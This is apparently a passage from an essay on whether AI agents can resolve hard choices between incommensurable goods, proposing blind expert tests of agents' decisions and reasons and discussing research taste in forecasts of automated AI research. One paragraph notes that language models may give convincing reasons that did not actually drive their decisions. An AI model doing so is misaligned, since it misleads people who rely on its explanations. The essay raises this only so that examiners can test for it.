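He also argues that a system could excel at many tasks and still be unable to resolve such conflicts rationally. He calls this "superishintelligence" because he thinks the system would fall short of true superintelligence. One explanation for this limit would be Wang's resolution problem, which is that present agents cannot form a preference by reconsidering their own aims.

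Tests of legal work so far don't settle how AI agents handle open-ended choices. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the assignments in one legal benchmark at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK explains that each assignment comes with a detailed brief, and that the model must find the relevant facts in several documents and meet every requirement. The person who wrote the brief has already decided what the client wants, so a high score doesn't show that a model can advise a client whether to accept a quick settlement or fight for a public ruling.

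The obvious reply to McCay is that people don't have a method for these choices either. Judges weigh rights against risk without a formula, and they often disagree. If neither option is better, there is no correct answer for an AI system to miss. If one option is better but people find it hard to tell which, an AI system might learn to identify it more often than they do. To replace a person, the system only has to make decisions as acceptable as that person's.

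This reply is strong against the idea that hard choices limit intelligence. A system that matched people on such choices and far exceeded them at everything else would still be more capable than any person. The reply is weaker as a forecast of automation, because people may insist that a person make certain decisions even when a machine would decide just as well. For example, a defendant may want a judge who can answer for the sentence. That preference would slow automation in the courts regardless of what AI can do.

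Copying one person's judgement also has different effects from employing many people. Suppose a health service has 100 dispatchers whose values of w are spread evenly from 200 to 350. On the original vaccine routes, about 42 would choose Route A and 58 would choose Route B. An agent that copied a typical dispatcher, with a w of 275, would choose Route B every time. Many dispatchers would make the same choice, but the service would stop using Route A. If the typical value were a bad one, nobody else's choices would offset it.

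### A Turing test for hard choices

McCay suggests that developers build models that recognise when they face this kind of choice, and mechanisms for dealing with it. To measure progress, he proposes a sort of Turing test. In the original, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For hard choices, experts could read the decisions that people and AI systems made on the same cases, and the reasons for them, without knowing who wrote what.

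The test would have to depend mostly on the reasons given for a decision. A simpler test could just count how often an agent's decision agreed with that of an expert picked at random. The table shows the scores this simpler test would produce on two kinds of case.

| | Experts split 90–10 | Experts split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert picked at random | 82% | 50% |
| An agent that predicts the majority | 90% | 50% |
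| A coin toss | 50% | 50% |

An agent could score higher than the experts on the easier cases just by predicting the majority view. McCay cares about the evenly split cases, where a coin toss would do as well as an expert.

Judging the reasons creates a different problem, because language models have learned from many court judgments and essays and may write convincing reasons that had no influence on the decision. An examiner could check by changing the case. If an agent says that it sided with the tenant because she was ill, it should be less inclined to do so when the tenant is healthy. The small improvement test would be another check, since a slight change in favour of one side should not settle a choice that really was hard.

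Recognising hard choices is easier to score. An examiner could mix cases that split experts evenly with cases on which nearly all of them agree, and ask the agent to pick out the hard ones. An agent that guessed at random or called every case hard would fail. The test would show whether an agent can predict expert disagreement, but experts may disagree because they lack information as well as because the options are incommensurable.

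### Research taste in forecasts

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development have to estimate how much the need for good judgement will slow it down. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AGI forecasts, separates coding from research taste in its model of AI research. Coding skill determines how quickly a company can carry out experiments, while research taste covers setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In this model, once AI has automated coding, the time it takes to automate the rest of AI research depends on how good its taste is by then and how fast that taste improves.

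The model measures taste relative to human researchers, and AI reaches the next milestone when it matches the best of them. This assumes the reply to McCay, that AI needs only to be as good as people and doesn't need a correct method for comparing unlike goods. The model also assumes that taste improves by degrees. If McCay were right that some choices can't be improved at all, this kind of forecast would give too early a date for any work that depended on them.

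Taste, or judgement, matters so much once AI can code quickly because it makes up much of the remaining work. Suppose a research project takes 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of judgement. If AI does the coding instantly but people still supply all the judgement, the project takes 20 hours instead of 100, so research goes five times as fast. If AI also does half of the judgement instantly, research goes ten times as fast. Both speedups would be smaller if we counted the time that experiments take to run.

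Poor taste also wastes computing power. If one in five of a human researcher's experiments is useful but only one in ten of an agent's, the agent needs twice as many experiments for the same number of findings. Faster coding doesn't help when all the company's computers are already in use.

Forecasters have much better data on AI's coding ability than on its taste, meaning how well it chooses what to study. They can plot several years of growth in the length of software tasks that AI completes, but they have no comparable record for taste. Their estimates of taste therefore rest more on judgement, and new evidence about taste could change a forecast more than another good coding score would.

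A larger version of the study by Kirgis and co-authors would be especially useful. If the original authors accepted agents' work about as often as they accepted other researchers' work, forecasts of automated research should move earlier. If they rejected the agents' work twenty times in a row, forecasts should move later, particularly if newer models kept getting better at the engineering and the authors still rejected the results. Bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, since twenty straight rejections would happen only about once in a million times if the true acceptance rate were one half.

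OpenAI's figure on interventions could also become more informative. If people intervened less often in tasks of the same length, and rarely to change the direction of the work, that would suggest that the agents' judgement was improving, unless the drop occurred only because people had started to give the agents easier tasks.

Neither result would show whether agents can choose the question. A funder could test this by giving agents and human researchers the same budget, letting both decide what to study, and asking outside experts to rate the findings a year later without knowing who produced them. The experts might disagree about which findings mattered most. If they disagreed as much about the human projects as about the agents', their disagreement would not be a reason to expect slower automation, though a low average rating for the agents still would be.
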